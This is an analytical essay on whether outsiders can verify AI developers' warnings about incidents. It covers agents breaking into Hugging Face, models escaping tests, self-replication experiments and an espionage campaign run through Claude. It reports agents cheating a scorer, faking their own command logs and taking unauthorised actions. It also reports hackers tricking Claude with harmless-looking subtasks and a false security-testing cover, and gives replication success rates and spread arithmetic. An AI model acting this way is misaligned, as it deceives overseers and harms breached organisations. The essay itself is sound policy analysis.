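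It is harder to check whether any person intended the attack. Some of the evidence comes from the victim, Hugging Face. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's timeline, said that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a mode that only simulates the result. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive said the company strongly believed there had been no malice on OpenAI's part. But Hugging Face's logs record only what the agents did, so they can't be used to check what people at OpenAI had told the agents to do.

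For that, the public relies on OpenAI and on three reviewers it let in, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which both study risks from advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of an improvised message board where some 1,200 agents had exchanged notes. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", so hundreds of agents sharing tools had looked to the company like one attacker.

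The reviewers found that OpenAI had told the agents to solve each task by exploiting one particular flaw and no other. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat instead. The transcripts suggested that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas Hugging Face and OpenAI had concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

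This is strong evidence against a human plot, but OpenAI set the dates the reviewers could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. The agreed scope left out the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The reviewers couldn't query the research model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they say they can't rule out that the model misled them, since it had taken part in the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of some of their own commands as an experiment.

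The reviewers took no payment from OpenAI, and they tested whether their data was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the transcript that had produced each one, and estimated from the results that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. Milgrom's argument for scepticism depends on the receiver being able to detect missing information, and this kind of sampling is one way to detect it.

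The claim that the danger had passed was the least reliable. On 16 July Hugging Face could vouch for its own network, but agents were still uncontained inside OpenAI's, where they gained new powers on 19 July. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. OpenAI therefore couldn't have reliably assured anyone that everything was under control when it made its announcement on 21 July.

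### Break-ins at other developers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic learned of these cases from its search, not from a victim's complaint. Some victims may have noticed an intruder without knowing whose it was, as Hugging Face did, while others may have noticed nothing. Few organisations can analyse an AI attack as Hugging Face did.

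Anthropic's count of three cases was too low. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company's first search covered 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth case, which it disclosed in September. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more. Unlike the senders in the game-theory models, Anthropic didn't know the whole truth. It gave the wrong number, apparently in good faith, because its first search wasn't thorough enough.

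Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. In these cases too, the developer's confirmation established whose model was responsible.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. British officials were the first to know and didn't need a warning from the developer, because they were running the test themselves.

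Developers also differ in the access they give outside reviewers. Anthropic's eight-week agreement with METR on its own incidents covers transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and allows employees to share confidential information. That should make it easier to find out whether the incidents were part of a wider pattern, which the review at OpenAI did not cover.

### What a foreign government could have checked

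A government outside the United States had neither company's records. The table grades the main claims from its point of view.

| Claim | 16 July | 21 July | Late August |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system broke into Hugging Face | Only through access Hugging Face controls | Only through access the two companies control | Partly by evidence handed over |
| The damage was limited | Only through access Hugging Face controls | Only through access the two companies control | Partly by evidence handed over |
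| The models were OpenAI's | Not at all, since nobody knew | Only through access the two companies control | Partly by evidence handed over |
| No person intended the attack | Not at all | Not at all, beyond the companies' word | Only through access OpenAI controls |
| The danger is over | Not at all, beyond Hugging Face's own network | Not at all | Only through access OpenAI controls |

On 16 July, a foreign government had little evidence beyond a statement from one company, Hugging Face. Thailand's national cyber agency relayed the statement to the public five days later in ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026), which attributed the main findings to the company. This was sensible even without proof, because Hugging Face asked users only to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to review recent activity on their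 accounts.

On 21 July the government could compare two companies' accounts. They agreed on whose models were responsible, but The Record noted that they described materially different routes into Hugging Face. Later reports resolved the difference by showing that the agents had used both exposed credentials and malicious datasets. OpenAI also revealed that its models had found a previously unknown flaw in a commercial software product, but it did not name the product for another week. By then the maker had fixed the flaw, according to Forlini. Foreign users of the product could then check whether their own copies needed the fix without relying on the rest of OpenAI's account.

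By late August, three detailed accounts were public, and some timed events to the minute. The agents had used several public web services, so a foreign government's investigators could look for matching entries in the logs of any service based in their own country. But the accounts were written summaries, and OpenAI kept the transcripts.

Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* reports that OpenAI's agents also left about 18,000 messages on a German-language wiki for programmers, where they swapped answers to test questions. European officials could read the public wiki without OpenAI's permission, although the messages alone might not have proved whose agents wrote them.

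### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had an advantage over most foreign authorities because OpenAI and Anthropic told it about the incidents before they became public, according to an official quoted in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 2 August it also gained powers to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against developers of general-purpose models. Its officials may now demand technical records, examine models and question staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office, which would monitor Chinese developers such as DeepSeek as well as American ones.

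These powers could move a claim up the scale. A developer that chooses its reviewers and sets their scope controls the evidence, but if the Commission can compel answers, it can ask about matters the developer would rather leave out.

The Commission began with written questions. More than 30 companies had received them by August, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). One of the subjects was whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of.

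In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission had wanted to know whether the break-ins had hit any organisations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

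The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during internal tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Lawyers quoted in October doubted that it does, while Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during research.

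Even if the Commission wins that argument, this route is too slow for an emergency. Nearly five months after the attack, the Commission had yet to open a formal investigation. Its powers may still encourage honesty, because a company that misleads it in July could face questions in October. But they may also make companies more reluctant to come forward. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission voluntarily and now face possible fines, so another company might keep quiet unless it expects to be worse off for doing so. A government whose market the developer doesn't serve would have much less power either to encourage honesty or to discourage disclosure.

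### Reach, shared stake and the theory at each date

The known damage was mostly in the United States, where OpenAI is based and where, according to The Stack, Hugging Face has its headquarters. People in many countries download models and software from Hugging Face, so the harm would have spread to users abroad if the agents had tampered with those files. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering.

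Hugging Face shared a fairly strong stake with its foreign users, because an intruder might return through their accounts if they kept using stolen credentials. It also had little to gain from a false alarm, since admitting a break-in is embarrassing for a company that stores other people's work. Its 16 July message therefore meets the condition for honest cheap talk, and a foreign government could reasonably believe it without seeing the logs.

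On 16 July, OpenAI hadn't yet connected its models with the attack, so outsiders could infer nothing from its silence, as in Dye's model. If a government had asked every AI company that day whether its models were responsible, OpenAI could have honestly but wrongly answered no.

OpenAI's admission on 21 July was believable because a company has little to gain by falsely confessing to a break-in. OpenAI probably shared little of the hazard, since an unprotected company abroad posed little danger to it, and the admission was very embarrassing. On those two facts alone, the theory predicts that OpenAI would stay silent. But by then Hugging Face had seen an OpenAI server's name in its own data and had reported the attack to law enforcement, so staying silent would have carried a serious risk of exposure. This can't be the whole explanation for such disclosures, though, because Anthropic disclosed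 break-ins it had found by searching its own files. Anthropic may have expected them to come out anyway, or valued a reputation for openness.

On 21 July, OpenAI's claim that the attack was an accident deserved little weight on its own, because the company would have wanted to say so in any case. Hugging Face's evidence that the agents had been after material connected with the test made the claim plausible. It's also unclear whether OpenAI was more inclined to overstate or understate the severity. The company had reason to play down the harm, so calling the incident "unprecedented" sounds candid, but the word also advertises how capable its models are.

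By late August, disclosure theory fits better, at least for the sequence of events. OpenAI's first statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention the alerts in June and early July. Milgrom's sceptical reader would have been right to suspect that something was missing, although OpenAI may not have connected the earlier alerts by then. Neither theory fully fits the question of intent, because answering it depended on access that OpenAI controlled.

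Schneier, a security expert, says the break-in would have been an international crisis if the models had come from a Chinese company. American investigators would have had the same logs from Hugging Face, possibly including the name of a Chinese server. They would have had to decide whether the break-in was an attack or a test gone wrong, and Beijing would have called it an accident in either case. To check Beijing's account, they would have needed the transcripts, which a Chinese developer might not have let American reviewers see.

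## A self-replicating AI system loose on the internet

A self-replicating AI system would obtain computing power elsewhere and copy itself there, so it would keep running even if its operator shut down the original. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed models that OpenAI was running, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting those models down. A stolen model is also different, because the thieves running it could still switch it off.

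*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report, defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the model's weights, the application code that lets the model act, and the software needed to run both. An agent that copies only its application code still needs a model on somebody's server, and the server's owner can cut off the agent's access.

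Nobody seems to have reported a complete case outside tests. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed "full escape" as hypothetical in October, after the summer's break-ins. A few days later, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, by two Anthropic researchers (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), also treated a working replicator as still to come.

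At least one partial case has been reported. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an experimental agent that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to scientists linked with the Chinese company Alibaba. The agent took computing power, and cryptocurrency could pay for more, but nobody reported that it had copied itself. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risks, describes a possible next step in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). An AI system could rent hardware from a cloud company that didn't know its customer was an AI, and the developer would then be unable to unplug it.

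### What models can do in tests

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) found that four simple agents could complete only the easiest of 12 tasks relevant to self-replication. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed a "red line" because two freely downloadable models, from Meta and Alibaba, had made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. The essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* noted that stronger models already existed and criticised the study's statistics.

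The Fudan researchers tested more models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). According to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026), 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed".

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported less alarming results from RepliBench (2025), a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing copies on new computers and staying there. They found that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. The models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies and keep them running. AISI cautioned that a model that passed every task separately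 might still fail to combine them.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Fudan tests covered self-replication from start to finish in an easy setting, where the model already had access to the computer it was copying itself to. RepliBench tested separate parts of a harder version of the task. Neither required a model to break into a computer and then install itself there.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, combined the two steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told a model to break into a second server and install a working model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

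| Model | Runs | Refusals | Successes | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models couldn't reach their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. Strictly speaking, only the Qwen models replicated themselves. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B was given a single prompt and spread from a machine in Canada through the United States and Finland to India in 2 hours 41 minutes.

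The test servers were easy targets because each had one simple flaw and no further defences, and the prompt named the server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world would be finding vulnerable servers with the expensive chips that large models need.

Success rates also fell along the chain. When the researchers ran the larger Qwen model from copies that earlier runs had installed, it succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. But a low rate may be enough, because a copy can keep trying. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a prototype on an isolated network. Its individual attacks often failed, but the population of copies kept trying until one worked. At 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average, which would take 8 to 17 hours if each took the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues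 give for one replication. They cite a median of 10 days for a company to detect an intruder. A population of copies grows if each makes more than one new copy before somebody removes it, so the outcome would depend heavily on the number of suitable targets.

Zhou and Freeman studied whether a replicator could run without expensive chips. They ran a model with 26 billion parameters (learned numbers) across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. It produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, so a 100-word paragraph would take about six minutes. In another test, GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated devices on a closed network in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate, although a replicator on such devices might take days to double in number.

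The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records several objections, including software executive Gregory Kurtzer's claim that the experiments showed no self-replication and no hacking. He has a point about the simulated devices, which had an open port that required no login and were too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model ran on a separate server. Anthropic's paper acknowledges both limits. The tests show that a model can manage the copying, but not that a population of household devices could sustain itself.

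### What outsiders saw of ordinary worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released one that disrupted much of the early internet. Universities captured copies and analyzed the code within days. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines was a rough guess based on the assumption that the worm had reached a tenth of the about 60,000 computers then online.

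Only Morris and those he told could have warned anyone before the worm spread. A friend of his posted an anonymous warning early the next morning, with instructions for blocking the worm. But the worm had disrupted the network carrying the message, and the warning arrived too late to help most sites.

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers in more than 190 countries. Infected machines tried to contact a list of web addresses that changed every day. Security researchers worked out the lists in advance, registered many of the addresses themselves and counted the machines that connected. Governments could therefore confirm the spread without relying on one another's claims, but investigators have never publicly proved who wrote the worm.

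An AI replicator might be harder to count than an ordinary worm. Copies of a worm all behave in much the same way, so a sample from one machine helps defenders find the others. In Air and colleagues' tests, the agents transferred the model by several methods and configured each copy differently. The larger Qwen model is 119 gigabytes, and a transfer of that size stands out on a hospital's network but is routine at an AI company.

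An early warning could leave far fewer machines to clean. Suppose the number of copies doubles at a steady rate and outsiders notice at about 8,000 copies, which takes 13 doublings from a single copy. They would notice after 39 days if each doubling takes three days, or after 13 hours if each takes an hour. A warning at eight copies would come ten doublings earlier, when there were about a thousandth as many machines to clean.

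### Grading the claims

| Claim | While there are few copies | Once it has spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| A program is copying itself between machines | By evidence handed over, or by the receiver's own observation if a copy is in its country | By its own observation |
| An AI model is directing it | By evidence handed over | By its own observation, if the model runs on the captured machines |
| A particular developer made the model | Only through access the developer controls, unless the weights are public | The same, although the receiver now has copies to compare |
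| No person is directing it | Not at all | Not at all |
| Its maker cannot stop it | Only through access the maker controls, and then only in part | The same |

A sender can make its early warning easier to verify by naming an infected machine in the receiver's country, which the receiver can then examine. If no copy has reached that country yet, the sender can share a sample of the program or describe the flaw it exploits. Either would show that the program could spread, but not that it was already loose.

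If the escaped model is a developer's best one, handing over a sample would give a rival valuable weights. Even the address of an infected machine could lead a rival to a copy. The sender might therefore describe the flaw and the network traffic but withhold the model. This problem doesn't arise if the model's weights are already public.

The receiver will have good reason to suspect that a person is behind the program. Models in tests have mostly copied themselves because someone told them to or put them under pressure. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts, even as models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. A captured copy might count decisively against the sender, since each copy in the four-country demonstration carried the original prompt. But a copy without incriminating instructions proves little, because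 a person could have removed them.

Testing whether the maker controls the copies is similarly one-sided. The maker can prove control by switching them off. If it says it can't switch them off, the receiver could inspect its failed attempts but couldn't rule out a hidden command.

### Could it stay in one country?

The four-country demonstration suggests that borders are not a major obstacle. Cloud companies rent out similar machines around the world, and shops in many countries sell the same cheap devices. ABC News reports that some experts find a takeover of the whole internet far-fetched because the internet is so divided, but a replicator could cross many borders without one. It is therefore safer to assume that a system on the open internet has near-global reach.

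A system could stay inside one country if it got loose on a military network with no outside connection, or if it depended on software that only that country used. That country might then be the only victim and have little reason to tell anyone. But the software barrier may not last. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI replicator, unlike ordinary malware, could work out how to use unfamiliar devices.

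A government might also release a replicator that mostly harmed a rival. A program can be selective, as the first version of the Conficker worm was when it avoided computers with Ukrainian keyboard layouts. But it can also spread beyond its target. NotPetya, malware that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukrainian accounting software in 2017 to companies in many countries, including Russia.

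Telling an AI system to respect a border may be even less reliable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) gave a very small model a list of three household devices and told it to refuse requests for any others. When asked to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list, the model produced the command anyway. A larger model would probably follow such a rule more often, but a replicator makes many copies, and only some of them need to break the rule for the system to cross the border.

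A self-replicating system that exploits a single flaw poses little threat to the sender once the sender has repaired its own machines. If the system can find new flaws, every copy abroad remains a threat to the sender. The two states therefore share the most risk from the most capable systems, except where the sender built the system to hurt the receiver and expects it to stay in the receiver's country.

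### Late and early warnings

Once the system has spread widely, a government doesn't need to trust a rival's warning that it exists. The warning is useful for the practical help it offers, such as a way to disable the copies, which engineers can test on an infected machine. The rival would say that nobody meant any harm whether or not that was true. The government needs to settle that question before it decides whether to retaliate, but not before it starts the clean-up.

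Early on, the receiver depends much more on the sender. A sender with a large shared stake and nothing to gain from a false alarm deserves belief even without proof. A rival may have something to gain if it asks for drastic precautions, such as shutting down data centres it would like to see idle. The receiver can still take less disruptive steps immediately, such as repairing the flaw and searching for the reported traffic, and delay the drastic ones until it finds a copy or the sender provides stronger evidence.

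Silence is probably the bigger danger at this stage, because a developer may hope to clean up before anyone notices. Suppose the developer thinks the system will spread abroad with probability p, and a warning now would prevent the resulting loss. In the yes/no game, the sender's expected loss from silence is then p × s, so it warns only if k is no greater than p × s. With s = 10 and k = 3, it stays quiet until p reaches 30%. An optimistic developer might not reach that estimate until there were too many copies to hide.

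## An espionage campaign run with Claude, reported in November 2025

A misuse campaign is a sustained effort by people to do harm with an AI system. It always has a culprit, unlike a self-replicating system, which might have nobody behind it. A foreign government's response to a warning will depend on who the culprit is. On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its Claude model to spy on companies and governments in several countries, and it blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

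### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. The hackers attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful" of them. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it found, alerted affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

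The hackers had written a program that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software. Each task looked harmless on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Claude searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. A person had to approve a few steps, such as the move from searching to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

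Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but it isn't clear what that percentage measures. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says the hardest part was building the program, which people did. The tactical work presumably excludes that effort, yet in a shorter summary published the same day, Anthropic credited Claude with 80 to 90% of the whole campaign. Anthropic also wrote in the summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output.

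The report didn't name the targets or include indicators of compromise (traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can look for in their own records). Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state had sponsored the group but, as The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted, the company didn't disclose how it had identified the hackers.

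Some of its reasons emerged later. In December Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), includes his written account of the evidence. Part of it came from the network the hackers had used to hide their location. The targets also resembled those of earlier Chinese operations, and the operators kept Chinese working hours, stopped for lunch and took Chinese national holidays off. Klein had already told CyberScoop that the group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of known Chinese state hackers, and that he couldn't reveal everything that pointed to China.

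### Doubts and denials

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had given them almost nothing to check. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, objected that the report had no indicators of compromise and described ordinary hacking tools that existing defences could detect. The Stack quoted a consultant's verdict of "90% Flex 10% Value", and according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some critics called the report "made up". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the hackers could have done as well with standard tools.

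Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements, but had not wanted to make them public. Graham said the recipients included other AI developers.

Some observers also had doubts about the culprit. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model, whose maker was likely to catch them, when they had their own private models. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. Graham's simpler explanation was that American models were the best available. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more hostile. He saw an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which companies scare the public into supporting rules that would eliminate freely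 available models.

China's Foreign Ministry rejected the charge the next day. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said he wasn't familiar with the details, dismissed the accusation as groundless and said China opposed hacking. He was answering a Bloomberg reporter who had mistakenly described Anthropic as the target of the spying. China would probably have denied the charge whether or not it was responsible, so the denial is little help in deciding whom to believe.

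Chinese accusations can be equally hard to check. Fortune (2025) reported in October that China's Ministry of State Security had accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of hacking China's national time centre. The ministry alleged that the NSA had stolen information from employees' phones in 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service, but did not name the brand.

### Later corroboration

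Little public evidence has since appeared to support Anthropic's account of the campaign, and none of the targets seems to have come forward. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking techniques, lists the campaign and attributes it to a group with a "likely China nexus". But the entry cites the same source for every technique, so it doesn't appear to add independent evidence.

Anthropic's wording has become slightly weaker. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, calls the November case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". It also warns that sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an attack, because AI lets individuals run operations that used to need a skilled team. The evidence from networks and working hours doesn't depend on sophistication. But the original report also stressed how professional and well funded the operation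 was, which is now weaker evidence of who was behind it.

The September report is better corroborated. It describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude against Ukrainian and other European targets, names seven of the group's hacking tools and includes a section for indicators of compromise. Anthropic says its attribution agrees with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western governments connect with Russia's foreign intelligence service. In July Microsoft, which could see the attacks without access to Anthropic's records, had independently described how the group took over hotel Wi-Fi systems and infected guests' devices.

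### Which claims a receiver could check

The grades for the November 2025 campaign depend on who receives the message. The table compares an organisation the hackers attacked with the government Anthropic accused.

| Claim | An organisation under attack | The Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers broke in | By its own observation, once it knows where to look | Only through access that Anthropic or the victims control |
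| Claude did most of the work | Only through access Anthropic controls | The same |
| The Chinese state sponsored the hackers | Only through access Anthropic controls, and then only in part | By its own observation, from its agencies' records |
| The campaign is over | By its own observation, but only for its own network | Not at all, unless its own agencies ran the campaign |

A target could use the warning even though the public report had no indicators, because Anthropic could tell it privately what to look for. The target could replace stolen passwords without deciding whether China was responsible. It still had to check for itself that the intruders had gone, since banning a Claude account doesn't remove anyone from a victim's network, and Anthropic found signs that the intruders had passed their access on to other teams.

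Only Anthropic could see how much of the work Claude did. A victim's logs might show commands arriving faster than a person could type them, but ordinary hacking software is fast too. Another AI company could use the shared indicators to search for the group among its own customers, which might confirm that the group existed but not what it had done with Claude.

Neither cheap-talk theory nor disclosure theory fits the attribution when Beijing is the receiver, because Beijing may know more than the sender. If a Chinese agency ran the campaign, somebody in the Chinese government knew far more about it than Anthropic did, and the agency would mainly learn from the accusation how much Anthropic had seen. If no agency was involved, the government could check its own records, although it might not know everything its contractors were doing.

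The accusation was more informative to third parties, such as the US Congress and allied governments. For most of them it was close to cheap talk, so Anthropic's interests matter. The company is unlikely to have invented the whole affair, because admitting that spies had used its product was embarrassing. But being outwitted by a powerful state is less embarrassing than being outwitted by amateurs, and Graham used the campaign to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. His oath gave him a stronger reason not to lie, since lying to Congress is a crime. It was less of a safeguard against an honest mistake, or against overconfidence in a judgement that suited the company. An outsider therefore has good reason to trust the claim that the break-ins happened more than the claim about who ordered them.

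Members of Congress mostly did not make this distinction. Representative Seth Magaziner said the Chinese government had just launched the first known AI-powered cyber attack on the United States, and asked why the president was letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China. Graham's written testimony described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may have been American, but Anthropic had not said that the campaign mainly targeted the United States.

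### The disclosure dilemma

An honest accuser may have good reason to withhold its proof. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson explained why in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), an article about nuclear intelligence. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* extends the argument to war crimes, trade and foreign investment, and to firms as well as states.

A state holding evidence faces a disclosure dilemma when publishing it would bring both a benefit and a harm. The benefit, which Carnegie and Carson call the incrimination benefit, is the political gain from proving that somebody broke the rules, or that the discloser did not. The harm, called the adaptation cost, comes when others learn from the evidence and change their behaviour.

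The Cuban Missile Crisis involved both. In 1962 the United States publicised its intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba, which won President Kennedy support at home and showed that Moscow had broken a pledge. A draft chapter by Carnegie and Carson quotes a CIA complaint, in a memo from March 1963, that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that alerted Serbian leaders and allowed them to return to destroy mass graves. Governments sometimes withhold such intelligence, as the United States did in 1978 when it had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme.

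Removing the sensitive details is a poor solution because states and firms sometimes have reasons to lie, so an accusation without details is less credible. Anthropic's November report had this weakness, since it described what Claude had done fairly fully but left out the evidence about who was giving the orders.

The same clues will be less useful in the next investigation because Anthropic's staff have mentioned lunch breaks and holidays. A Chinese group can now work through both, and hackers elsewhere can keep Chinese working hours to put the blame on China.

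The dilemma is a weaker explanation for the missing indicators of compromise. Carnegie and Carson point out that disclosure does little harm when the other side will adapt anyway. The hackers knew Anthropic had caught them because it had banned their accounts, so they would probably have replaced their servers whatever it published. Some indicators might have identified a victim or revealed how Anthropic detected the group, but Klein didn't give either reason to CyberScoop.

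When disclosing proof would harm the accuser, its silence is also harder to interpret. The accuser may have weak proof, or strong proof that it can't reveal without harming itself, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

Carnegie and Carson propose giving the evidence in confidence to an international organisation, which would examine it and publish only its conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed such procedures, which led the United States to share intelligence that helped the tribunal indict Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader. Almost half of international organisations have some process for handling confidential information, by Carnegie and Carson's count. A state can still choose which secrets to submit, so it can direct the organisation's attention towards its rivals. An accused state would also have to trust the organisation, and Beijing might not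 if the evidence came from an American company and Chinese officials could not see it.

### Influence campaigns

Propagandists need an audience, so outsiders can usually check more of what they do than of what spies do. Anthropic lists influence operations among the kinds of misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suppose an AI developer warns a government about such a campaign. Operators working for another state have opened a research centre in the country as a front, and the local staff don't know whom they are really working for. The operators use the developer's model to forge leaked documents and write articles, which they place in news outlets under the names of invented journalists.

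The government could send investigators to the research centre, question its staff and find out who paid them. Editors could ask a suspicious contributor to prove their identity. The supposed author of a leaked document could say whether it was genuine, although readers might not believe the answer. Anyone could read the articles, and the outlets could count their readers to get some idea of how serious the campaign was.

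Only the developer could see that the operators had used its model. Bank records might lead investigators from the research centre to the state behind it, but a careful state would use intermediaries and could deny any connection with them. If the centre had deceived its staff and published forgeries, the host government might still have grounds under local law to close it without establishing who was paying.

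### How the culprit changes the shared stake

A message to a government about its own spies is an accusation, even if the sender calls it a warning. The receiver doesn't need protection from the campaign and probably benefits from it, so the two sides have no shared stake in stopping it. The sender may still persuade the receiver to stop, but only by threatening exposure or retaliation. This is one argument for proposals to exclude incidents blamed on a state from notification channels.

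Rival states can share an interest in stopping criminals. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic described hackers it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One hacker downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. Another broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The hackers also stole victims' access keys for AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

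In attacks like these, hackers can use a poorly protected company to get into companies abroad. If American and Chinese firms use the same supplier, each government has a selfish reason to want the other to act on a warning. A government has less at stake if the criminals avoid its country, and it may tolerate them, especially if they sometimes do it favours.

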